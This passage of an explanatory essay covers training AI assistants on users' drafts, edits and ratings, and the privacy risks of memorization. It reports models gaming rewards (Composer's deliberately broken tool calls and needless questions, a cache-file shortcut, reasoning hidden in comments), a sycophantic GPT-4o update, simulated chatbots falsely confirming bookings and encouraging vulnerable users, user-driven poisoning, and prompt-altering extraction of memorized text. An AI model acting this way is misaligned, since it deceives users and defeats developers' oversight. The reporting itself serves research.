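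GitHub's engineers first trained a model on the company's pull requests, which are sets of finished changes that programmers submit for colleagues to review. A pull request resembles a record of editing because it lists the old and new lines. The resulting model performed worse than one with no special training. It was too cautious. It avoided unfinished code, tended not to change the line a programmer was typing, and often suggested nothing.

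The engineers concluded that pull requests left out most of what the model needed. Pull requests show the final code but not the steps in between, the order of those steps, or the edits that the programmer abandoned. They also contain almost no examples of moments when the assistant should suggest nothing, such as when a programmer is halfway through typing a name.

GitHub recorded the editing sessions of volunteers inside the company. Fine-tuning on these recordings produced the first model that beat the untuned ones. The engineers also found that a smaller set of high-quality edits produced better models than a larger, less carefully selected set.

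After that, they used reinforcement learning to teach the model to recognize bad suggestions. The reward came from a large reasoning model that graded suggestions against written criteria, including whether the change was easy to read on screen. This let them train on code for which nobody had recorded the next edit.

Zed had a similar experience when it tried reconstructing edits from finished code on GitHub, using a language model to guess the steps in between. The result was "too clean", without the typos and second thoughts of real programming. Zed then switched to traces from people who had opted in. It takes the state of their code at some moment, has a large model from Anthropic predict the next edit, and trains its own small model to copy that prediction rather than what the person wrote next.

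This design shows that much of a trace's value can lie in the realistic, half-finished situation it captures. The design isn't necessarily more private, because Zed's second model, Zeta2, rewrote the whole passage around the cursor, so the text it learned to produce could still include the user's own code. The large model often treated the last few characters a user had typed as a mistake and deleted them, until Zed changed the model's instructions.

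GitHub and Zed make a convincing case that drafts contain something finished work doesn't. But neither has published a score for its failed attempt, and GitHub hasn't given the size of its datasets, so outsiders can't tell how large the advantage was. Sweep, another maker of coding tools, trained a next-edit model on about 100,000 examples from openly licensed repositories, according to its *Show HN* post. It then used reinforcement learning with automatic checks that the code was well formed and not too long. A next-edit model can evidently be built without recording users, though Sweep's example doesn't show that such a model is as good as one trained on users' edits.

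The result also may not extend to other products. Examples of editing help a model that predicts edits, but data on the order in which people type is less useful for an assistant that writes a whole email at once.

### Fewer interruptions, not more accepted suggestions

Cursor trained its suggestion model, Tab, on what users accepted and rejected. Jackson and colleagues explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the probability that the programmer accepts is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

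$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25.$$

The model earns the most reward by making a suggestion only when the programmer is more than 25% likely to accept it. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on whether the model can move on to another part of the code.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These changes almost cancel out, so the total number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$).

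The same calculation works for the three updates GitHub released in 2025. GitHub gave each update to a small share of users and compared it with the model in use at the time.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions, relative to the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | 1.01 |
| GitHub, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | 1.30 |
| GitHub, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 1.00 |
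| GitHub, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | 0.96 |

Only the April release led programmers to accept many more suggestions. In May the number stayed the same, and in November it fell slightly.

This calculation assumes that both models had the same number of opportunities to make a suggestion and the acceptance rate is the share of all suggestions accepted, not an average of each user's rate. It also counts a one-word suggestion and a twenty-line one equally. If accepted suggestions became longer or better, programmers gained more than this calculation suggests.

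Fewer interruptions are still an improvement. Suppose Cursor's old model made 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 30. The new one would make 79, and they would still accept about 30. They would ignore 49 suggestions instead of 70, which is 30% fewer. Users had told GitHub that it showed too many suggestions, and they hid suggestions less often after each update.

A company can reduce interruptions without training a text generator on anyone's code. GitHub added examples in which the right action was to do nothing, and raised the threshold for showing a suggestion. Jackson and colleagues describe an older version of Copilot that scored suggestions with a simple statistical model and hid any that scored below 15%. The model had 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the last suggestion. How often suggestions should appear is partly a matter of taste,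 and some programmers told GitHub they wanted more. Copilot got a setting in October 2026 that lets each user choose how readily suggestions appear, according to the VS Code blog.

It is hard to say how much of any improvement came from traces, because the companies changed other things too. GitHub's April release shortened the format of the model's answers. Its November release used new synthetic data from larger models, and it made suggestions appear faster by shortening prompts and reusing more earlier computation. Zed improved its model's view of other files and changed the underlying model, though the new underlying model accounted for only about a 1% gain in acceptance.

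Speed alone may affect how helpful suggestions are. Zed later released a version that was also trained only on opt-in data but wrote a third as much text for each suggestion. Typical response times fell by 28% and explicit rejections by 4.1%, while the acceptance rate rose by just 0.51%.

Companies can also make large improvements with other data. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a model for Copilot's ordinary code completion, which continues the code at the cursor. GitHub trained it on selected public and internal code from nearly ten million repositories, then on synthetic examples. GitHub doesn't list users' edits among the training data. Programmers accepted the model's suggestions 12% more often and kept 20% more suggested code.

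GitHub did use developers' behaviour to measure the result. It had found that a high acceptance rate can just mean that a model makes many short, easy suggestions, so it began to count how much of the accepted code they kept. A company needs some record of what users do to measure this, but it can use counts without training a model on the code.

### How much data, and from whom

The useful datasets are small by the standards of AI companies. Kleine Buening and colleagues used 14,000 conversations, and Zed used nearly 100,000 examples for Zeta2. Zed reports that its opt-in programme produced 250,000 to 300,000 usable requests a week, so its volunteers could supply as many examples as Zeta2 used in about three days. A dataset can be too small. Sweep's *Open sourcing a 1.5B parameter Next-Edit Autocomplete Model* lists as a weakness of Zed's first model that it was trained on only a few hundred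 examples. But these results don't suggest that a company needs millions of people's drafts for fine-tuning.

The variety of people matters as well as the amount of data. Jin and colleagues trained one model on conversations from 1,268 people and another on the same amount of data from just 10. The model trained on more people did better, and it kept its advantage as the researchers added data. A company that relies on volunteers should therefore take a little data from many of them and check whether they include beginners and people who use less common programming languages. GitHub's employees, for example, probably don't make the mistakes that beginners do.

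A model may not need other people's data to learn one person's preferences. In a test with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, Kleine Buening and colleagues adapted a model through conversation alone. After 50 exchanges, a judge preferred its answers to the original model's more than 85% of the time. An assistant can also learn from edits without training. In *DoubleAgents*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that helps people organise seminars and turns their corrections into written rules and email templates. The ten participants in a two-day study became more comfortable leaving tasks to it.

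The best argument for collecting data from everyone is that Cursor needs fresh user reactions after every update. Its engineers now gather them in 1.5 to 2 hours. If they collected from only one user in a hundred, they would have to accept about ten times as much random error in each update or wait a hundred times as long, about a week, for the same precision. Cursor hasn't said how much precision an update needs. The method also requires a lot of data, and it mainly reduced interruptions, which GitHub also did with other techniques.

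A company that wants to justify collecting users' data by default could train one model on volunteers' data and another on the same amount of data collected by default, then compare how well each serves people who didn't volunteer. It could repeat the test with more of the data collected by default to measure the effect of the extra data. None of the companies discussed here has published such a comparison. Until one does, the evidence supports collecting carefully chosen drafts and edits from some people, and volunteers have so far been able to provide them.

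## Whether users' reactions teach models to help or to please

Even if volunteers can supply enough data, a company still has to decide what to reward. It wants a model that helps people, but its software can't record help directly. The software can record whether a user kept the assistant's paragraphs, clicked a thumbs-up or came back the next week. These records are often a fair guide to what the user wanted, because people tend to keep text that suits them. But users may also keep a paragraph because they are in a hurry, or like an answer because it flatters them.

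The harder a company trains a model on such a stand-in, the more these exceptions matter. *Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to say what pleases the user at the expense of what is true or useful. Companies have found both in models that learned from real users.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

In March 2026 Cursor's engineers explained how they train their coding model, Composer, on the reactions of the people using it. Jackson and colleagues can release a new version as often as every five hours:

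1. Cursor collects data from people's work with the current version.
2. Software converts users' responses into rewards.
3. The engineers use the rewards to calculate how to adjust all the model's numbers.
4. They test the new version, partly on the company's own benchmark, to check that it hasn't become much worse at anything.
5. If the results are good, they release it and start again.

Cursor tested the results on users of Composer 1.5. The model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%. The gains were modest, and the shorter wait may explain some of the drop in complaints. Cursor doesn't give the number of users or a margin of error.

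Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. It reads files and runs programs by issuing commands called tool calls. The engineers originally threw out any example with a broken tool call, so Composer learned to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. If a success earns 1 and a failure −1, a task with a 20% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.6, while a broken call earns 0. With these rewards, a broken call is the better choice whenever the chance of success is below half. The engineers fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

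Composer also learned to ask unnecessary questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written, so when an edit was risky, it asked the user to clarify the request instead. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but this reward never made asking worse than editing, and without a correction the model would have edited less and less. The engineers noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward. Cursor Tab also gets no reward when it suggests nothing, but in its case this is useful because it keeps the model from interrupting the user.

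### Which failures would users notice?

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live use gives a model more opportunities to cheat. But they expect real users to be less forgiving than a simulation, so that each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

The argument holds only if the reward "truly captures what users want", a condition the engineers state themselves. Training reinforced both of Composer's tricks because neither lowered its reward. Cursor found the needless questions by monitoring how often the model edited code, and doesn't mention user complaints. It doesn't explain how it found the broken tool calls.

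Cheating in simulations can also be caught, though somebody has to look for it. Composer's successor had to rebuild features that had been deleted from a codebase, and Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that monitoring tools caught it in one case recovering a deleted function's definition from a leftover cache file. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes another model that began leaving long passages of its reasoning in code comments, which the company also noticed during training.

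Training on real use removes one problem with simulated environments. Federico Cassano of Cursor says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell that it is in a simulation, and then tries tricks that work only there.

How well users expose cheating depends on what they can see. A programmer will soon notice an assistant that won't edit anything, or code that crashes, but may miss a security hole in code that works, or a test that the model weakened until it passed. Composer typically receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, while a security hole can stay hidden for months after the model has been rewarded for the code.

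Users are also less likely to check an answer they already believe. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) analyses a company that wants its model to look as reliable as advertised to users who don't know how reliable it is in their field. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does best by moving some answers towards what users already believe, even though it gains nothing from agreement itself. If users check every answer equally often, it does best by exaggerating in the other direction. In this analysis, the company always does better by distorting some answers than by reporting them all truthfully, whatever the pattern of checking.

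This result is theoretical and concerns a company's strategy, not model training. But a reward that falls whenever a user catches a mistake could create a similar incentive. Users would catch errors that surprise them but miss ones that confirm their views.

### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, as well as "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday 27 April the company had noticed the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

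The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but it also believes that users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Other changes in the update included new ways to use fresher data and remember earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that all the changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. The ratings therefore probably contributed to the sycophancy, but OpenAI's account doesn't show how much.

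OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company's automated tests also looked good, though none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

This counts against the argument that real users expose bad behaviour, because their approval was a reason to release the model. But OpenAI monitored user feedback, among other signals, in the two days after launch, so users may have helped to reveal the problem. People can enjoy flattery in a brief trial and object to it later.

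OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when users' ratings are good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### How a slight preference for agreement grows

Training can turn a small bias in people's ratings into a large one in the model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the usual method, in which a company learns a reward from people's choices between answers and then trains the model to earn more of it. In the ideal case, the trained model gives each answer $y$ to a request $x$ the probability

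$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{k\, r(x,y)}}{Z(x)},$$

where $r$ is the reward, $k$ measures how hard the company trains, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that, before training on preferences, a model agrees with a user's false statement 30% of the time and corrects it 70% of the time. When people compare the two kinds of answer, 60% prefer agreement. In the standard model of such choices, agreement then earns $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ more reward than correction, and training multiplies the odds of agreement by $1.5^k$, where a larger $k$ means stronger optimization for reward. The model agrees 39% of the time with $k = 1$ and 76% of the time with $k = 5$. With $k = 10$ it agrees 96% of the time, so it corrects the user only 4% of the time even though 40% of people preferred the correction.

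The change is smaller if the model rarely agreed before training. From a starting rate of 1%, training with $k = 5$ would raise agreement to 7%. A company can therefore reduce the danger by starting with a model that rarely abandons a correct answer to agree with a user.

Shapira and colleagues also found such reward gaps in experiments, and sycophancy shifted in every set-up. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with the user, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising. In the example, a penalty of 0.41 would keep agreement at 30%. The company needs software to recognise agreement, and it has to be careful not to penalise agreement with users who are right, since that would reward the model for contradicting the truth.

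### From simulated manipulation to real ratings

Before the GPT-4o episode, researchers had warned that training on users' ratings could produce worse behavior than flattery. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small open models on feedback from simulated users. In one scenario, a user asks a chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking software fails without the user seeing it. The simulated users tended to give bad feedback when the chatbot admitted the error, and after training the chatbot told them the booking had succeeded.

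In another scenario, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs. Only 2% of them were gullible or dependent and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. It learned to recognise and encourage that 2%, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't change, probably because the tests contained nothing that triggered the behaviour.

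The researchers then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false booking confirmations, but the chatbot began discouraging people from booking, which was harder to detect. Mixing in safety training had little effect on behaviour in the therapy scenario but improved the models' scores on the standard tests, so it could have given developers false confidence.

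Williams and colleagues showed that training on users' feedback can teach models to manipulate users, but not how often this would happen in a product. No real people took part in their experiments, the models are now old and small, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected manipulation to be rewarded.

A later experiment on real users had milder effects. For *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Meta trained a chatbot partly to earn heart reactions, which users had given to about one message in a thousand. They tested two versions against the original, with at least a million prompts each. The version trained harder to earn hearts received 28% more of them. It was more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. It also often said goodbye unnecessarily, because people tend to leave a heart at the end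 of a conversation.

A 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. Messages containing "bye" would rise from about 720 to 2,800 per 100,000. The model's helpfulness score, given by a separate system trained on experts' judgements, fell by 16%. When the researchers gave hearts less weight in training, the score fell by only 4% and the model still received 9.7% more hearts, so the loss in helpfulness depended on that weight.

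Han and colleagues also found that their reward sometimes penalized correct refusals, because users seldom react with a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. They needed a separate safety reward to correct this.

Real ratings also show a more serious bias. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined over 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. Conversations that could lead people to believe something false received more thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which people handed their moral judgements or personal decisions to the assistant. The same was true when people seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when people had acted on the assistant's words or judgements against their own values, partly because many of them already regretted it.

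These ratings suggest that people penalise harm they recognise, but reward some harmful answers when they don't notice the harm. They don't show what the same people would have thought of a better answer.

But a company doesn't have to train on raw ratings. The researchers also tested a system that Anthropic trained to score answers for being helpful, honest and harmless. They wrote 360 prompts meant to draw out the worrying behaviour, had Claude answer each one up to 32 times, and picked the answer the system scored highest. This didn't make the behaviour much more or less common. The system's broader training seems to have removed most of the bias in users' ratings, but it didn't teach the system to favour better answers. None of these later studies found a deployed model that had learned to single out vulnerable users.

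### Users who rate in bad faith

Some users may deliberately mislead a model that learns from them. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single ordinary user could change how a shared model answers everyone, using only prompts and ratings. The affected models repeated invented facts and false financial news, or wrote insecure code. Their general abilities hardly changed, so an ordinary benchmark wouldn't have revealed the problem.

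The researchers used small open models. In one set of tests, misleading examples made up a tenth of the training data, far more than one person could contribute to a product with millions of users. But a few hundred interactions were enough, and Hillel and colleagues cite evidence that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share of the data.

Asking for volunteers doesn't keep out someone who wants to corrupt a model, because they will volunteer too, and they will make up a larger share of a smaller group. Collecting data by default dilutes the attack, but the attacker can leave the setting on. Limiting each person's influence, as clipping does in Gboard's training, helps in both cases, but an attacker can get around the limit by opening more accounts.

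### Why edits may be a better guide than ratings

A thumbs-up takes a moment and records a first impression. If people judge more carefully when they have to use the result, their edits should be closer than a thumbs-up to what they want after some thought.

Edits also give a model less reason to flatter the user when the text is meant for someone else. Ruth might enjoy hearing that her email is excellent, but she still deleted the grovelling last line because she could imagine her manager reading it. This protection is limited, because if a draft exaggerates how badly her manager has treated her, she may agree with it and leave the exaggeration in.

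About 50 cases in *Who's in Charge?* show both the promise and the limits of edits. People sent partners, former partners and relatives messages that Claude had written or coached, and then came back upset. "It wasn't me," some wrote. Their later judgement was much better evidence than a quick rating would have been. But anyone who sent the draft unchanged would have looked satisfied in a record of edits too, because only what happened afterwards showed that the draft was wrong for them.

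The following table compares the signals a company could use. The weaknesses in the third column are partly observed and partly predictions.

| Signal | What it measures | How a model could raise it without helping | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or heart | The first impression of the few people who rate | Flattery, agreement, cheerful goodbyes | Errors the user can't see, and most users' opinions |
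| Acceptance | Whether text looked good enough to insert | Many short, easy suggestions | Whether the user deletes it a minute later |
| Amount of editing | What the user bothered to change | Avoiding risky text, or writing more than anyone will check | Flaws that are too much trouble to fix |
| Dissatisfied follow-up | Whether the user complains | Hiding failures, or ending the conversation | People who give up without complaining |
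| Later survival | Whether the text is still there after days or weeks | Writing code that nobody wants to touch | Hidden faults, and good text deleted for other reasons |
| Return visits | Whether the user comes back | Encouraging dependence | Which answer made the difference |

Return visits reflect what the company wants at least as much as what the user wants, even though they look like a long-term measure of satisfaction. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were linked to return visits. New users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up ratings. But a model that learned to attract hearts became less helpful.

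Whether code survives in the codebase is the most convincing signal of how good it is, since somebody has to run and maintain it. Cursor already uses survival to compare versions of Composer. But if Cursor trained and released a new version every five hours, it would be 144 versions further on after 30 days, and the surviving code would be evidence about a model that nobody uses any more. Fast training therefore gives a company a reason to rely on users' immediate reactions, which are easier to game. The company could train on those reactions and use survival to decide which versions to keep.

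Jackson and colleagues expect this conflict to ease as Composer takes on longer tasks. Users will respond less often, but they will judge a finished result instead of a single edit, which should make their feedback clearer. But a finished result is larger and harder to inspect, so users may overlook more of its faults.

Later signals also reduce users' privacy, because the company has to keep checking what becomes of the text. It can limit this by having the user's computer compare the versions and send back only the percentage of the text that was kept. The company would then learn how much Ruth changed without learning what she wrote.

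### Text people keep because fixing it is too much work

Suppose Ruth dislikes one sentence in a draft. Rewriting it would take her 30 seconds, but getting rid of it is worth only 20 seconds to her, so she leaves it in. Because she didn't change it, the company counts the sentence as a success. If 10,000 other people make the same choice for the same reason, they might together have given up as much as 55 hours to be rid of the flaw, yet the company would count them all as satisfied.

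If training treats unedited text as good, it doesn't discourage flaws that users consider too small to fix. The model may even learn to produce text that people don't bother to correct. Someone might fix a clumsy phrase in a two-line email but skim past it in a two-page one. If each edit lowers the reward, a longer draft could score higher because its reader stopped making corrections.

The bias is probably worst for people who are tired, rushed or unsure of their writing. Someone who finds it hard to write in English may need the most help but make the fewest changes to a model's draft. If developers trained on everyone's edits by default, they would include this person's records but mistake the lack of edits for approval.

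A company could measure the problem by asking some volunteers to correct a draft as thoroughly as if they had unlimited time, then comparing their edits with what people normally change. Besides having consented, volunteers have the advantage that the company can ask them what they meant. Collecting more records from users it can't question would not correct the error.

### Learning from the model's own words

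If Ruth keeps three of the assistant's paragraphs and replaces one line, the model wrote most of her finished email. Training the model to imitate that email would mainly teach it to write as it already does.

Small biases can also grow from one round of training to the next. As an invented example, suppose half the model's emails end with "Thank you in advance", and users keep this ending 95% of the time and a plainer one 90% of the time. If the company trains the model to reproduce the endings users keep, the odds of "Thank you in advance" rise by a factor of about 1.06 per round. After 50 rounds, or about ten days with a five-hour cycle, 94% of emails would have it. The company would probably notice this change but might miss a less obvious one.

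Training on users' choices can spread a bias even if nobody likes it. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) points out that a user's choice between two answers doesn't record the reason for it, and that the model wrote both answers. Suppose a model's clearest drafts also recommend a particular brand. Users keep them because they are clear, and training on those choices makes the recommendations more common too. Adding more users wouldn't help, because they would all be choosing among the same model's drafts.

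Ruth wrote the replacement for the last line, "Can we talk on Thursday?", herself. It is the only part of the email that could teach the model something new about how she writes to her manager. The finished email doesn't show which words are hers, so the company needs the record of her edits to find that line. That record may also contain the diagnosis she deleted.

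## How private text can leak

A stranger could learn the diagnosis Ruth deleted from a model trained on the record of her edits, or by reading the stored record. Most research is about leaks through models, and most of its evidence comes from experiments. The harms from stored copies are better documented. Contractors have read real users' conversations, and a court has ordered OpenAI to hand over millions of conversations.

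### Memorization and extraction

A model has *memorized* a passage when training has made the passage so probable that the model can reproduce it. *Extraction* means getting the model to reproduce the passage. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test. Researchers take 100 tokens of training data, give the model the first 50, and check whether it continues with exactly the other 50.

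A model that reproduces a passage has not necessarily memorized it. If the prompt contains the passage and an instruction to repeat it, a capable model will repeat it even if the passage was not in its training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore recommends running the same test on similar passages that the model was not trained on.

For Ruth, the exact wording matters less than the link between her and her illness. A model that outputs the name of a common disease reveals nothing about her. *TRAP* (2026) tests for such links by fine-tuning a model on medical cases, each with its own identifier, and then asking for the diagnosis from the identifier alone. The model can answer reliably only if it memorized which patient has which disease.

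### The planted-secret test

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, found a way to measure memorization even when a model never outputs the secret:

1. Take a sentence with a gap, such as "The random number is ___", and fill the gap with random digits.
2. Add the sentence to the training data, once or many times.
3. Train the model as usual.
4. Calculate how probable the model finds the sentence with each possible number in the gap, and rank the numbers from most to least probable.

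If $|R|$ is the number of possible secrets, the *exposure* of the planted one is

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2(\text{rank}).$$

There are a billion nine-digit numbers, and $\log_2$ of a billion is about 30. If the planted number comes first, its exposure is about $30 - 0 = 30$ bits. If it comes 1,000th, its exposure is about $30 - 10 = 20$ bits, and an attacker who works down the list will find it on the 1,000th guess. A number in the middle of the list has an exposure of 1, as expected if the model had learned nothing about it.

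People may not come across a secret by accident even when its exposure is high. In one small model, the planted number 281265017 ranked first out of a billion, but the model's most likely next digit after "The random number is" was 0. Someone who typed those words and accepted the suggestions would have got a different number, although a search program could still find the planted one.

Carlini and colleagues applied the test to Smart Compose, which suggests endings for sentences in emails. Google trained it on the emails of millions of users. The researchers planted phrases of random words between one and 10,000 times among more than a billion sequences. After 10,000 copies, exposure reached only about 10, which means the model was roughly 1,000 times as likely to produce the planted phrase as a random alternative. That exposure was far too low for extraction, and the model showed no measurable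 memorization of very rare phrases.

The results were worse for privacy with small collections of email. The researchers trained separate models on the messages of individual employees of Enron, an energy company whose emails became public during a federal investigation. They tried to extract ten real credit card and social security numbers from these emails, and recovered three within hours. The usual techniques for stopping a model from fitting its training data too closely did not prevent memorization.

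One reason for the difference is that training on a few megabytes repeats the same text many times, whereas each secret made up a much smaller share of Smart Compose's training data. This is a problem for companies that want to learn from drafts, because small, carefully chosen datasets seem to work best for fine-tuning. A company that trains on such a dataset several times may face a risk closer to that of the Enron models than to that of Smart Compose.

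### From planted numbers to whole books

By 2021 researchers had extracted hundreds of passages from a language model, some of them rare and sensitive. Later work found that larger models memorize more and that models are more likely to memorize repeated text, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). Early versions of ChatGPT would output training data when given simple, repetitive prompts.

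Companies have since added safeguards, so Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each one the opening of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more. The table shows how much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* they recovered in long, nearly exact stretches.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Altered versions of the instruction before the model complied |
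|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | None needed |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | None needed |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 |

The alterations included random capital letters and words in the wrong order. The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table is not a ranking. They recovered 10% of a book or less in most of their experiments, which covered eleven books still in copyright.

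These results show that safeguards on a commercial model can fail, but a bestseller is much easier to extract than an email. Many copies and quotations of the book are online, and an attacker can look up its first sentence, while few people apart from Ruth's manager would know how her email begins.

In a more worrying experiment, Zhang and Mireshghallah (*Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, 2026) gave models only the names of 200 people in the Enron emails and asked for their email addresses. They left out any address that followed an obvious pattern. The largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, produced 31 of the 200 addresses. After the researchers used reinforcement learning to improve its answers to about a thousand factual questions, none of which contained an email address, it produced 74.

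The training had apparently made it easier to retrieve information the model had already memorized. The model refused as often as before. It had not become better at inventing plausible addresses either, since the models never produced any of the 100 fictional ones that the researchers used as a check.

Fine-tuning can have a similar effect. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes how a researcher fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public developer service and then extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles that the model had memorized before the fine-tuning.

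The Enron emails and newspaper articles are public, so neither experiment shows that a model would reveal a draft held by one company. But both show that the results of a leak test go out of date quickly. A company could test a model, find almost no leaks, train it further on harmless material and release a version that leaks more than the one it tested.

### Copying words or passing on a score

The risk depends heavily on how a company uses a text. Training a model to imitate the text makes the model more likely to produce every word of it, including the private ones. A reward that records only whether a user kept an answer carries at most one bit of information, while a random nine-digit number contains about 30.

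Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) measured this difference at Google in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*. They generated several thousand short programs, some containing file paths with the names of invented people, such as a folder belonging to "MeganCollins". They trained one model to imitate the programs. They trained another on its own attempts, which were scored by a reward model trained on the programs. They also tried direct preference training, which is closely related to the method that learns from the original and edited versions of a text.

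| Use of the programs in training | Ordinary code memorized | File paths with personal names reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 17.6% | 50% |
| Training a reward model | 0.9% | 0% |
| Direct preference training | 18.2% to 19.5% | 0.6% |

The preference training used different models from the other two, so the comparison is only approximate. The comparison still matters for edits, because preference training handles partial corrections better than imitation does but memorized just as much ordinary code. A company that wants to learn from Ruth's corrections without storing her words in the model would do better to turn them into a reward. The reward model would still be trained on her words, but users normally can't access it.

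The prompts used in reinforcement learning can also contain private text. Pappu and colleagues found that their model memorized fewer than 0.5% of these prompts after 70 passes over them. In *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), Barbero, Gu and colleagues nevertheless got a model to output some of its reinforcement learning questions word for word by prompting it with little more than the marker that opens a user's turn. Training had made the model about a million times as likely to output some of the questions, and the researchers don't know why.

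Their method works only on open models, whose users control these markers, and the questions were mathematics problems. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) notes that little research exists on how memorization carries through reinforcement learning. For now, training with rewards looks much safer than training by imitation, but it may still pass on some private text.

Reinforcement learning also does not reliably remove what a model memorized earlier. When Pappu and colleagues applied it to a model that had memorized 319 programs, between 43% and 47% of them stayed memorized. Whether the model retained the file paths depended more on the settings. Before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model reproduced them in 54.8% of its completions. This fell to 12.6% when the researchers allowed large changes from the model's starting point, but did not fall when they allowed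 only small ones.

Companies can also fine-tune a model by training a small set of added numbers and leaving the original ones unchanged, a technique called LoRA. According to *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025), models fine-tuned this way are highly resistant to extraction of their training data.

### Why drafts are a hard case

Whether a model memorizes a secret depends on whether it could have copied the secret from its input. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) trained models to turn rough emails into formal ones and planted a four-digit code in each finished email. With 10,000 possible codes, the highest possible exposure, a measure of memorization, is about 13.3.

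When the rough draft also contained the code, the model learned to copy it into the finished email. When later given the draft without the code, the model could not recall it, even after 64 repetitions in training. When only the finished email contained the code, the model had to memorize it. After eight repetitions, a small model had a median exposure of 4, which puts the right code among the 625 most likely. After 16 repetitions, the right code usually ranked first, and the model often produced it outright.

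The pattern was the same on a practical task, sorting messages from bank customers. A 20-billion-parameter model reached the maximum median exposure after 16 repetitions when the code was not visible in its input, but median exposure was still below 1.2 after 64 repetitions when it was.

So the same email can be fairly safe or quite dangerous to train on. The table below applies the results to Ruth's diagnosis. Its last column is a prediction, since nobody has run these tests on real editing records.

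| What the company trains the model to do | Where the diagnosis appears | Likely memorization |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite a rough draft that contains the diagnosis, keeping it in | Input and target | Very low |
| Turn Ruth's draft into the email she sent | Input only | Probably low |
| Predict what she types or pastes next | Target only | High |
| Imitate every saved version | Target, once for each version that contains it | High, and higher with more versions |

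The prediction is least certain for a secret that appears only in the input. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) describes leakage of such secrets as a separate danger that earlier research had largely ignored.

Drafts are most useful for training a model to predict the next edit, but this task may also be the most likely to make the model memorize them. When Ruth pastes the line from her clinic letter, the model can't infer from the earlier text of the email which illness the line will name. Zed trains on a larger model's prediction instead of the user's next words, which should reduce this risk, though the larger model can repeat private text already on the screen.

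Autosave makes the problem worse. The email Ruth sent doesn't contain the diagnosis, so a company that trained only on sent emails would never show it to the model. Suppose that 16 of her 40 saved versions do contain it. They differ slightly because she kept typing, but such near-duplicates still add to memorization. *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing duplicates, summarises earlier work as finding that a near-duplicate has about 0.8 times the effect of an exact copy. The 16 versions would then count as

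$$1 + 15 \times 0.8 = 13$$

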